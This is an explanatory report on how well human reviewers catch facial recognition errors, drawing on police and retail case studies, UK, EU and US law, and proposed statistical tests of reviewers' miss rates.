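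## What human review of face matches has caught and missed in practice

Police and shops have used people to check face matches for over a decade, but few have counted the errors those people caught. When an operator rejects a wrong match from a candidate list, usually no one records the software's error, and the person wrongly matched never learns of the search. A missed error becomes public only if the person it harms can prove their innocence and finds out that face recognition played a part. Figures are unlikely to include people who plead guilty to get out of jail sooner, or whom police question and release without explanation.

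News reports are therefore a poor guide to how often reviewers fail. Suppose software produces 1,000 false matches in each of two cities. Reviewers accept 20 of them in the first city and 200 in the second, but detectives in the second city check alibis more carefully, so one innocent person goes to jail in each. Newspapers would carry one story from each city, although reviewers missed 2 percent of the false matches in the first and 20 percent in the second. Such stories are more useful for showing how an error gets past several people in a row.

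### Inspecting the checks on British searches

When the Home Office published the laboratory test that found bias in the police database search, it cited human review as the protection. It wrote in its *Summary* of the test that police were "confident that established training, processes and operational practices protect the public". Forces had reissued guidance to remind trained users of the manual safeguards. But the APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, said the technology had gone into use "without adequate safeguards".

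The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, also examined the matter at the Home Office's request and reported in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a search result is intelligence rather than evidence, or that they had to make further enquiries before acting on it. Others made too few enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the results that they took "inappropriate investigative action".

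These failures occurred during further enquiries, the most important stage because it is the only check that does not rely on comparing the same two photographs.

The inspectors also found problems that arose before human review began. Some users had uploaded blurred images or images with several faces, which made reliable matches less likely. Forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, and the people in them can still be falsely matched. CaraComp adds that police did not always log their searches, so someone could become a suspect with no record of why.

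The phrase "a small number of cases" does not give an error rate. About 216,000 of the searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match, but the published findings do not include how many of those matches operators rejected or how many of the rejections were correct. The inspection is good evidence that the safeguard sometimes fails, but it does not show whether it fails for one in a hundred false matches or one in three.

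Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, replied that the police remain committed to using the technology ethically and proportionately, and was pleased that the inspectors had recognised its "exciting possibilities". The reply, as reported, did not address the investigators who mistook a lead for evidence. Pete Fussey, who had earlier criticised the police for lowering the threshold, said the inspectors' examples showed officers accepting the computer's suggestions without questioning them. The inspectors want stronger national standards and a clearer legal framework. A week before their report came out, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced government plans for an independent watchdog.

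One British case shows how human review can fail to catch a false match. *Facial Recognition and Wrongful Arrest*, by the blogger rawveg, describes police arriving at the door of Alvi Choudhury, 26. The Guardian reported that they arrested him over a burglary in a city about 100 miles away. Thames Valley Police said officers had made their own visual assessment after the software suggested a match. If so, the officers agreed with the software's mistake.

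### What the data regulator could see

The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, audited several police forces' use of facial recognition. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the regulator found mixed results and asked for clear senior oversight of the staff who use the technology. Muncaster (2026), in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*, reports that in five audits, forces complied better when using live cameras than when searching databases.

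That is backwards for anyone worried about wrongful arrest, because a person wrongly flagged by a live camera can at least show an officer identification on the spot.

The audits assessed compliance with data protection law, not how many errors reviewers catch, so a force with good paperwork could still have reviewers who are poor at matching faces. The regulator also depends on what others tell it. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, said it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The Ombudsman who examined Robodebt similarly relied on information from others, although nobody has accused the Home Office of deliberately misleading the regulator.

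Essex Police paused its live facial recognition cameras before its audit because it had identified possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO. Pausing the whole system stops correct alerts as well as false ones, but it doesn't rely on an officer spotting each error in the street.

### Robert Williams in Detroit

In October 2018, a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. Police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for the theft. The case is unusually well documented because Williams later sued the city with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

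An examiner at the Michigan State Police had the first chance to stop the error. The examiner used a dim still from the shop's security video to search a database of driving licence and police photographs. The software listed Williams only as the ninth candidate, from an expired licence photograph. It did not return his current licence photograph, which was also in the database. If Williams had been the thief, the newer photograph should have matched the still at least as well. The examiner nevertheless sent his name to Detroit as an investigative lead.

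A detective could then have checked where Williams was on the day of the theft. Instead, the police put his old photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him out. The contractor had never seen the thief in person and had only watched the video the police took the still from, so she was in effect repeating the software's comparison.

A line-up is weak evidence after a face search, even when the witness was present at the crime. If a witness would pick a guilty suspect 70 percent of the time and an innocent one 10 percent of the time, being picked multiplies the odds of guilt by seven. But face recognition software selects people because they look like the culprit. If the witness would pick an innocent look-alike 60 percent of the time, being picked multiplies the odds by less than 1.2. Police who treat the line-up as a second piece of evidence are mostly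 counting the same resemblance twice.

A prosecutor and a magistrate could also have stopped the case by refusing to approve the arrest warrant, but they had to rely on what the detective gave them. In January 2020, police arrested Williams outside his house in front of his family and kept him in custody for about 30 hours. During questioning, he held the picture of the thief beside his own face, and the detectives could see the difference. By Williams's account, one of them said the computer must have got it wrong.

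Anyone could have made that comparison before the arrest. Detroit settled the lawsuit in 2024 for $300,000 and agreed that its police would not arrest people based on a face match alone. The city also agreed that police would not follow a face match with a line-up unless they had independent evidence linking the suspect to the crime. The second rule is more useful because it stops police from treating the line-up itself as independent evidence.

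### Angela Lipps in Tennessee

Even more people were involved in the case of Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee. A woman had used a false military identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks in Fargo, North Dakota. Face recognition software suggested Lipps as a match. According to WDAY News, a Fargo broadcaster, a detective looked at her driving licence photograph and social media pages and wrote that she seemed to be the suspect, based on her face, build and hair.

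The detective who reviewed the match had more pictures than the software did. But they were all pictures of Lipps, and a good look-alike will resemble the culprit in most pictures. Lipps said she had never been to North Dakota and that the Fargo police had not called her before the arrest. Requesting her bank records would have given the police evidence that did not depend on her appearance.

US marshals arrested Lipps in July 2025, and she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail waiting for North Dakota to collect her. A court deciding whether to send someone to another state checks whether they are the person named in the warrant, not whether the warrant names the right person. Lipps was the person named, so a judge could do this check correctly without catching the error.

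Her lawyer in North Dakota obtained her bank records, which showed her making deposits and purchases in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. Fargo police interviewed her in December, and prosecutors dropped the case five days later, on Christmas Eve, after she had spent more than five months in custody. The evidence that cleared her had existed before her arrest.

### New York searches without a supervisor

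The New York City Police Department (NYPD) has a rule that should prevent such arrests by treating a face match only as a lead, not as grounds for an arrest. In November 2026, the city's inspector general for the police published a review of the department's use of facial recognition. According to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*, the inspector general found that the department largely complied with the city's surveillance technology law but had gaps in training, oversight and record keeping.

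In 2025, the department's Intelligence Division ran about 26,000 face recognition analyses, about a third of them without a supervisor's review, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026). CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026) puts the number without that review at about 8,700. These searches were not necessarily fully automated, since someone may still have compared the faces, but they lacked the second reviewer they should have had.

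The tally of skipped reviews shows that staff broke a rule, but not how many people came under suspicion as a result. That depends on how often those 8,700 analyses put forward a stranger, which nobody has published. If one in 100 did, and supervisors would have caught half of these errors, the missing reviews let through about 43. If only one in 10,000 did, the expected number is less than one.

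Some investigators also used photographs of celebrities as stand-ins for a suspect, against department policy. The software would then find people who looked like the celebrity, and a supervisor who compared them with the photograph could correctly confirm the resemblance and still miss the error. To catch it, the supervisor would have to ask where the probe image came from.

The inspector general's report makes 17 recommendations and includes a letter from the Legal Aid Society (2025), which represents defendants who cannot afford a lawyer. In the letter, the society had asked for an investigation and described the case of Trevis Williams, whom police arrested in April 2025 over an act of public lewdness in Manhattan. Williams is 6 feet 2 inches tall and says the man the police wanted was 5 feet 6.

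A photograph of a face does not show height, so an operator could accept this match without seeing anything wrong. The arresting officers could see Williams's height, yet he spent two days in custody. His lawyer, Diane Akerman, says prosecutors carried on even after the defence had given them evidence that he was nowhere near the scene. They eventually dropped the case. If Akerman is right, the people handling the case had the information they needed but either did not believe it or did not act on it.

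The NYPD searches photographs of people with past arrests and people on parole, according to its policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026). Someone with an old arrest therefore risks being wrongly matched in each new search, while a New Yorker whom the police have never photographed does not, however poor the review.

### Counting the known arrests

Counts of wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the United States vary by source. The Washington Post knew of eight as of January 2025. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, has counted at least seven confirmed misidentifications, six of them involving Black people, according to CaraComp. The Legal Aid Society has seen seven wrongful arrests over five years in New York alone.

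None of the Post's eight cases came from New York, so the two lists do not overlap. With Angela Lipps's case, they make at least 16, and a Florida case brings the total to at least 17. Police in Jacksonville Beach had Robert Dillon arrested in 2024 over an attempt to lure a child, after software rated him a 93 percent match. That figure is a similarity score, but it is easy to mistake for a 93 percent chance of guilt. Dillon lived on the other side of the state, near Fort Myers, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

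The true number is probably much higher than 17. Legal Aid found its seven cases because its lawyers do a great deal of criminal work in one city and knew what to look for. Other large cities are unlikely to have far fewer such cases per search. Nobody there has identified them, probably because defendants often don't learn that the police used face recognition.

South Wales Police says its use of the technology has never led to a wrongful arrest, Computer Weekly reports. That may well be true, but the same difficulty applies, because a force can only count the errors it has discovered.

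These lists also can't show how much of the racial imbalance comes from reviewers. Most of the people on them are Black, but software that confuses Black faces more often would produce that result, as would a database with many Black people in it or officers who check Black suspects' alibis less carefully.

The Post's reporters concluded that basic police work, such as checking an alibi or comparing tattoos, could have cleared most of the eight before their arrest. This is good evidence that police could have caught the errors, but weaker evidence about how well people match faces, since the reporters had no way to find cases in which a careful reviewer had already stopped an error. In *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (2025), Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, considers the technology too dangerous for the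 police whether or not it is accurate. If he is right, better review would not be enough.

### Live cameras and the choice of denominator

Live systems produce better counts because officers can log each alert. Police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces in a five-month trial, which led to 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts, according to Bot Mutiny. Civil Liberties Australia, a campaign group, disputes how the police calculated the error rate.

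As with the Metropolitan Police's live system, the error rate depends on what the errors are divided by. Nine errors in 1.38 million scans is 0.00065 percent. If each arrest followed a separate correct alert, there were at least 131 alerts, and up to 7 percent of them were wrong. The share is lower if some correct alerts did not lead to an arrest.

Nine errors are also too few to show whether the low overall rate hides differences between groups. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026) raised that risk when the trial had reached 905,117 faces. If a minority made up 5 percent of the faces and accounted for three of the nine errors, its error rate would be 9.5 times everyone else's. If it accounted for two of the nine, its rate would be 5.4 times everyone else's.

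Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts in 2024–25 involved Black people, according to the force's annual report. That fits the laboratory results for live systems, but ten cases are a small sample.

A live system also makes it hard to establish which alerts were wrong. An officer who stops someone and checks their identity can usually tell whether the alert was correct. If the operator dismisses an alert and nobody stops the person, the operator's opinion is the only evidence, even when the alert was correct. Error counts from live systems therefore depend partly on the judgement of the reviewers they are supposed to help assess.

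Even a very low count of false alerts may be impossible to check. The Metropolitan Police used cameras on lampposts in Croydon, south London, with staff monitoring them remotely and officers waiting in the street. The force reported almost half a million scans and "just one false alert", but Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* points out that it has not released the full evaluation.

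Officers can affect who bears the risk of a false match by choosing whom to check. In South Wales, they can photograph a person in the street and search for a match. Bot Mutiny notes that ethnic minorities made up 24 percent of the people officers chose for these checks in 2025, but about 7 percent of the population. That is roughly four times as many checks per head as for everyone else. This does not prove that officers were biased, because the people in the streets where they work may differ from the general population. But even software that was equally accurate for every group would produce about four times as many false matches per head for ethnic minorities.

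### Alerts in shops

The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores until 2020 to spot people it suspected of past theft. The software compared shoppers with a watchlist and sent alerts to the phones of employees, who decided what to do. In a December 2023 complaint, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches.

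Some of these matches should have been easy to reject, unlike the close look-alikes that fool passport officers. In one incident, the software matched a Black woman to an image that employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". They called the police and asked the woman to leave before they realised the mistake. In another, an employee stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. The employees acted on the alert before looking at the picture, and may not have looked at it at all.

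Other errors were invisible to any single reviewer. Over five days, one watchlist image set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores, from New York to Seattle. An employee in Seattle who saw one plausible alert could not know about the rest. A simple program that checked for matches to the same person in distant cities at the same time would have exposed the problem on the first day.

Rite Aid had a way to learn from its reviewers, because it moved to a system in which employees could report a "bad match" and told them to do so. The commission alleged that the company did not make sure they did, or track how often alerts were wrong. False matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas. The company disputed the allegations and said they concerned a pilot programme in a limited number of stores. It accepted a settlement that bans it from using face recognition for security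 for five years.

The supermarket company Foodstuffs North Island trialled facial recognition in 25 New Zealand stores for about seven months in 2024. Two trained employees had to agree that the faces matched before anyone approached a customer. According to the Privacy Commissioner's inquiry, published in June 2025, the system produced 1,742 alerts, and staff confirmed 1,208 of them as matches.

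That leaves 534 alerts, or 31 percent, that staff did not confirm. This is the closest public figure to a count of errors that reviewers caught, though some of the 534 may have been correct alerts that staff rejected or could not settle. The 1,208 confirmed matches may also include errors that both employees missed. In April 2024, staff in Rotorua mistook Te Ani Solomon, a Māori shopper, for a woman the store had banned. Foodstuffs apologised and called it human error. It also raised the threshold for an alert from 90 to 92.5 percent, which reduced the number of look-alikes that staff had to judge.

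The supermarket trial looks either better or worse than the police deployments, depending on the denominator.

| | Scans | Alerts | Wrong or unconfirmed | Per million scans | Share of alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Western Australia Police | 1.4 million | at least 131 (estimate) | 9 | 6.5 | up to 7% |
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | about 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | about 3 | 0.5% |
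| Foodstuffs North Island | 226 million | 1,742 | 534 | 2.4 | 31% |

Foodstuffs has the lowest rate per scan and by far the highest per alert. The comparison is rough because its cameras scanned the same shoppers many times and its figure includes every alert that staff did not confirm. The rate per alert is probably high partly because few people who enter a supermarket are on its watchlist. Without review by the two employees, up to 534 more alerts could have ended with staff confronting a customer.

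The commissioner concluded that the trial complied with New Zealand's privacy law, largely because of such safeguards, but remained concerned about accuracy for Māori and Pacific people.

Human reviewers can also add errors of their own. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) reports that staff at a Sainsbury's in London confronted Warren Rajah after the system sent an alert about somebody else. They looked back and forth between a phone and his face, then told him to leave. Sainsbury's and Facewatch, which supplies the system, both said that the technology had worked and that staff had approached the wrong man.

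In April 2025, staff at a B&M shop in Cardiff told Byron Long he was barred for stealing goods worth £75 on an earlier visit. Security footage confirmed that he had bought one packet of cat treats and paid for it. The software seems to have recognised him correctly, because the face on the watchlist was apparently his own. An employee who carefully compared the two faces would have confirmed the match, so someone had to watch the footage of the earlier visit to find the error.

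## What the law requires of the human reviewer

In Detroit and Fargo, someone approved the software's match before police made an arrest. Under many laws on automated decisions, that approval changes which rules apply, even if the reviewer did little more than agree.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human review of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions based "solely" on automation, 14 emphasise staff discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines "meaningful" in any detail.

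### Decisions based "solely" on automation

The best-known restriction on automated decisions, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

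European data protection authorities say in their guidance that a reviewer's involvement must be more than "a token gesture". They are trying to stop companies from avoiding Article 22 by paying someone to click "approve".

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice considered another way around the rule, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, the company gave her only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the calculation to her, and the bank could not have explained it because it did not know how the calculation worked.

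After SCHUFA, a person's signature on a decision does not settle whether the decision was automated, because a court also has to ask how much the score determined the outcome. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost every case. But the EU court set no percentage, and a high rate of agreement does not by itself show whether anyone reviewed the files, since a loan officer who reads every file may agree with an accurate score as often as one who never opens a file.

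Some official guidance treats frequent agreement with the algorithm as a sign that a decision is really automated. But staff could do harm if they disagreed more often just to prove their independence. If an algorithm makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions and staff override 100 of those decisions, at least 50 of the overrides reverse correct decisions.

### Meaningful human involvement in UK law

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using software to evaluate personal characteristics. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

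The same Act made full automation easier by allowing organisations to automate most significant decisions if they inform the people affected and let them respond, reach a human reviewer and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, including biometric data that identifies someone. A lender whose staff merely sign off on a score could therefore acknowledge that its decisions are automated and continue making them with these safeguards. But a police force whose operators merely sign off on face matches would need explicit consent or a law that requires or authorises the decision.

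The Home Office maintains that police face matching is not automated decision-making, because officers decide what to do with a match. Under the 2025 wording, whether this is right depends on what officers do in practice, and police inspectors found that some had acted on a match without making enough further enquiries.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to the design of a system as well as its use. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include face searches and many tools for hiring, credit scoring and public administration. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended text, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation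 bias.

An organisation could meet most of these requirements on paper even if its reviewers missed most of the errors. Awareness of automation bias is a particularly weak protection, since general warnings did little in the face-matching experiments. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses how authorities might check compliance, from simple checklists to expensive studies of whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button, but not whether reviewers press it at the right time.

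Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The rule does not specify whether the second person may know the first one's answer. Knowing it could sway them, because a label from another person influences reviewers about as much as one from a computer. Both people may also compare the same two photographs, and then neither adds the independent evidence that would expose a close look-alike.

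The EU or a member state can pass a law that removes the two-person requirement for policing, migration, border control or asylum if it considers the requirement disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refused entry. The other duties in Article 14 still apply when the requirement is removed.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes face searches, citing late technical standards as one reason. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the first of these standards came out that month and the rest were still in development.

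A public authority whose system is in use before December 2027 has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the system's design changes significantly before then. A private system in use before December 2027 does not have to comply until its design changes significantly.

### What the Court of Appeal said about the human check

*Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020) directly affects British police, unlike the AI Act, which does not apply in the UK. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police's use of live face recognition in Cardiff, where its cameras had probably scanned his face in a shopping street and outside an arms fair. The Court of Appeal ruled in his favour in August 2020, finding that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where, and that the force had not properly assessed the effects on people's privacy.

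The court also found that the force had breached its equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their work may affect different groups. The force had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer would not disclose its training data, but the court held that commercial secrecy did not release the force from its duty. The force had recorded who set off its false alerts, but it automatically deleted the data of everyone who did not match, so it could not calculate an error rate for each group.

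A lower court was reassured that officers checked each match before acting. The Court of Appeal gave two reasons why this was not enough. First, the equality duty concerns the process a public body follows, so checking individual matches cannot replace an enquiry into bias. Second, people also make mistakes, especially when they identify faces. English judges have long had to warn juries about this when a case depends on a disputed identification.

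The court did not find that the software was biased, and its ruling does not forbid police from using biased software. A force that measures any bias and gives proper thought to the results may still use the software, as long as it complies with other laws, including the ban on discrimination. But case review does not excuse a public body from an audit, so a force cannot skip the measurement because an officer looks at every match.

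### The UK government's proposals

In November 2026, after a public consultation, the British government proposed to write a similar principle into law. The Home Office says the law will make clear that police technologies must undergo independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog could seek an injunction to stop a force that broke the rules from using a technology. The government also plans a code of practice for police and another for businesses, including shops.

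The announcement does not mention a similar test for the people who check the matches. It does quote Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, who counts "a real police officer making the final decision" among the reasons for confidence in live face recognition.

The Home Office's fuller response to the consultation, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), extends the plans to other public bodies and would merge existing oversight roles into the new watchdog. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, holds one of those roles and supports the proposals. But in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks what "meaningful oversight" will look like in practice and whether the watchdog will have enough money. He also reports that he has seen police forces use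 live face recognition in different ways. Parliament has not yet passed any of the proposals.

Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* warns the government against copying the EU's AI Act, whose safeguards it calls "at best vague". The exception to the two-person rule supports that criticism.

### American rules on arrests

Several US states have narrower rules that limit what police may do with a face recognition match. Under a 2020 Washington State law, police cannot use a match as the only basis for probable cause, the level of suspicion they need for an arrest. Colorado and Alabama have similar rules. Washington also requires "meaningful human review" of important decisions that use face recognition, and defines it as review by trained people with the authority to change the decision. This is more specific than most policies, but it sets no standard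 for how many errors reviewers must catch.

A rule against relying only on a face match has the same weakness as one against "solely" automated decisions, because a little extra evidence can satisfy it. Detroit police had such evidence against Robert Williams, a line-up that added almost nothing to the match. Maryland's 2024 law is stronger because it requires police to support a match with additional, independently obtained evidence.

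Detroit's 2024 settlement with Williams restricts arrests and line-ups in a similar way. It also requires the police to train officers on the risks of face recognition, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and to audit every case since 2017 in which they used it to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

These rules have an advantage over Article 14 because they do not depend on reviewers being good at comparing faces. Even an operator who accepts every look-alike does less damage if a detective must then find evidence unrelated to appearance. But a judge who approves a warrant sees mainly what the police submit, so the rules still depend on officers to look for that evidence and report it honestly.

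### Green's argument against human oversight rules

Ben Green argues that laws requiring human oversight can do harm because people cannot do the job these laws assign them. Policies that call for meaningful oversight generally expect reviewers to have the power to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. Many judges already have the power to disagree, but often use it badly. Explanations of an algorithm can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without removing it.

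Green also argues that lawmakers who assume oversight works may approve tools they would otherwise reject, and answer doubts about those tools by pointing to the reviewer. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and that a judge's freedom to ignore such a score is not enough to justify using it.

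Green would first require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and does not want governments to remove the reviewers and let algorithms decide alone. Green would ban some uses outright, including police face recognition. For other uses, whether an agency could use the algorithm would depend on how much the decision calls for individual judgement and how well the algorithm has performed in open and rigorous tests.

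| | Little need for individual judgement | Great need for individual judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People alone |
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants staff to work with an algorithm would have to show that this improves decisions and that staff can oversee the algorithm. Green suggests laboratory tests, first with ordinary people and then with the staff who would use the tool, and continued monitoring once it is in use. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve new surveillance technology.

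Some of the evidence has changed since Green wrote. In the Colorado child welfare trial, social workers who saw a risk score seem to have protected children better than those who did not. A system can also meet one of Green's two requirements and fail the other. In the face matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, people made better decisions with the machine's help but oversaw it poorly, because the machine alone would have been more accurate. An agency would need to decide which comparison matters more, based on whether its real alternative is unaided staff or full automation.

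Despite these objections, it is still reasonable to demand evidence. The Colorado county, for example, ran a randomised trial to find out whether its staff could use the score well.

### What a reviewer provides besides correcting errors

The best reply to Green is that accuracy is only one reason to want a person in the process. Someone who loses a benefit may also want to hear why, answer the accusation and know who is responsible for the decision. Although critical of human review, Clyde (2021) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that people want decisions that others can explain and justify to them, and that reviewers who only check a machine's work miss this.

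A reviewer can help people challenge a decision even without being more accurate than the algorithm. An operator who confirms a face match can name the features that persuaded them, which gives a defence lawyer something to dispute. A benefits officer who hears an appeal can accept a payslip that the system never had. Green agrees that people should be involved in decisions that require ethical judgement and attention to context.

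These benefits require contact between the reviewer and the person affected. The operator who looks through a candidate list never hears from the people on it, who usually don't know about the search. An appeal provides that contact, but as Green objects, it comes after the harm and depends on the injured person to act, which few people in Michigan did.

The reply therefore supports requiring reasons and a hearing, but gives little support for treating the reviewer as a remedy for bias. The law could separately require agencies to give people someone to talk to, whatever that person's error rate, and to produce evidence before claiming that their reviewers catch the algorithm's mistakes.

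Clyde also argues that an organisation with enough staff to review every decision properly would not need automation. That is wrong for a face search, where a person can examine the 50 photographs that the software selects but could not search all 16 million.

### Who takes the blame

Both critics worry that the reviewer ends up with responsibility but little control. Green writes that after Williams's arrest became public, the companies behind the technology blamed the investigators. Detroit's police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and insisted that face recognition had not failed. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Green thinks the chief and the companies were more to blame, because they chose to use a poorly tested system in a city with a large Black population.

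The detective had some control, since he could have checked Williams's whereabouts before the arrest, and the chief was right that the investigation was bad. But the detective did not write the department's rules, and a department that acts on matches without requiring independent evidence should expect some bad investigations.

One test of whether blame is fair is who could most easily have prevented the error. In the British test of the Cognitec software, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 cut the share of searches for Black volunteers that wrongly returned a stranger from 5.5 to 0.6 percent. To achieve the same reduction at the lower threshold, operators would have had to reject every stranger in about 89 percent of the searches that returned one. The higher threshold also reduced the share of searches that found the right person, from 99.0 to 97.4 percent overall. Only managers can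 decide whether to accept that trade-off, so when an operator accepts a close look-alike, the error is partly a result of the managers' choice.

An operator who never looks at the photographs deserves blame whatever the threshold. One who looks carefully but still misjudges the match is harder to blame, particularly if the employer never tested the operator's ability to match faces.

The law often holds the organisation responsible, even if public criticism falls on its staff. Bridges brought his case against the chief constable of South Wales, and the city of Detroit paid Williams. Such cases depend on someone discovering the error. After British police wrongly arrested Alvi Choudhury, a committee of the UK Parliament asked the Home Office how it tracks arrests that follow a mistaken face match, and how many there have been.

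## How an organisation can test whether its reviewers correct errors

The National Physical Laboratory tested the British police software in 2025, but its test did not cover "operator adjudication", the step reviewers carry out. In its *Summary* of the test, the Home Office relies on that step to protect the public. To know how much protection it gives, the Home Office would need the reviewers' miss rate, which nobody has published.

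Operators cannot work out from their own logs what share of the software's false matches they catch, because the logs record any false match they accept as a successful match. Suppose the software returns 30 false matches in one group and 50 in another, and an operator catches 27 in the first and 30 in the second. The log will show almost the same number of errors for both groups, although the operator missed 3 in the first and 20 in the second. If the operator became careless, the log would show fewer errors, and the software would seem to have improved.

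### Planting cases with known answers

The most direct test is to slip cases with known answers into reviewers' ordinary work. For a police face search, it could go like this:

1. Photograph volunteers from each group who are not in the database, run the searches privately and keep those that return a plausible stranger.
2. Add searches for volunteers whose pictures are in the database under invented names. Otherwise, an operator who rejected everyone would get a perfect score.
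3. Give the planted searches ordinary case numbers, offences and image quality, and spread them across operators and shifts.
4. Record each operator's first judgement, if possible before they see the software's score or ranking, and then their final decision.
5. Stop each planted case before anyone investigates the stranger, who is a real person with a custody photograph.
6. For each group, calculate the share of planted errors that operators accepted (the miss rate) and the share of correct matches that they rejected (the wrong override rate).

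Recording both judgements helps show whether an operator could not tell two faces apart or noticed the difference but deferred to the software.

The laboratory's 401 volunteers could be a good source of test images, since they agreed to further evaluations of face recognition for policing. Testers would have to film them again with ordinary security cameras, because their existing photographs are mostly much clearer than CCTV stills.

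Finding enough errors is harder for groups on which the software does well. At the rates the laboratory measured with a threshold of 0.80, collecting 200 errors would take about 3,600 searches for Black volunteers and 500,000 for white ones. At 0.70, about 1,700 searches for white volunteers would be enough, but reviewers would find many of the extra strangers easier to reject, so the measured miss rate would probably be too low.

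To estimate how many errors reviewers miss in real searches, testers should plant strangers whom the software returns at the setting police use. To find out whether reviewers are worse at judging one group's faces, testers need look-alikes of equal difficulty in every group. Matching look-alikes by similarity score does not guarantee equal difficulty, because the software gives higher scores to strangers in some groups than in others.

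A planted case cannot safely go as far as an arrest. Bot Mutiny reports that some investigators skimped on the later enquiries. To check for this, auditors could read a random sample of real case files and look for evidence that does not depend on the suspect's appearance.

### How many planted errors a test needs

If reviewers accept six of 60 planted errors, their measured miss rate is 10 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 20 percent, which is too wide for the organisation to tell whether they miss one error in 20 or one in five.

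Comparing two groups takes more cases. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of planted errors in each group should be about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

A test needs about 200 planted errors per group to distinguish an acceptance rate of 10 percent from one of 20 percent. If reviewers then accepted 20 errors in one group and 40 in the other, the confidence interval for the difference would run from about 3 to 17 percentage points. Distinguishing 10 percent from 15 percent takes about 680 errors per group. With only 60 per group, a test would detect a true difference between rates of 10 and 20 percent only about a third of the time, so a non-significant result would be weak evidence that the rates are equal.

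These figures assume that every judgement is independent. But some operators are much better than others, so ten judgements by one person provide less information than one judgement each by ten people. If each operator judges *m* planted errors, and the correlation between one operator's results is *ρ*, the effective sample size is

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

If 20 operators judge ten errors each, and judgments by the same operator have a correlation of 0.1, the 200 judgments provide only as much information as about 105 independent ones. Using many photographs of the same volunteer causes a similar loss.

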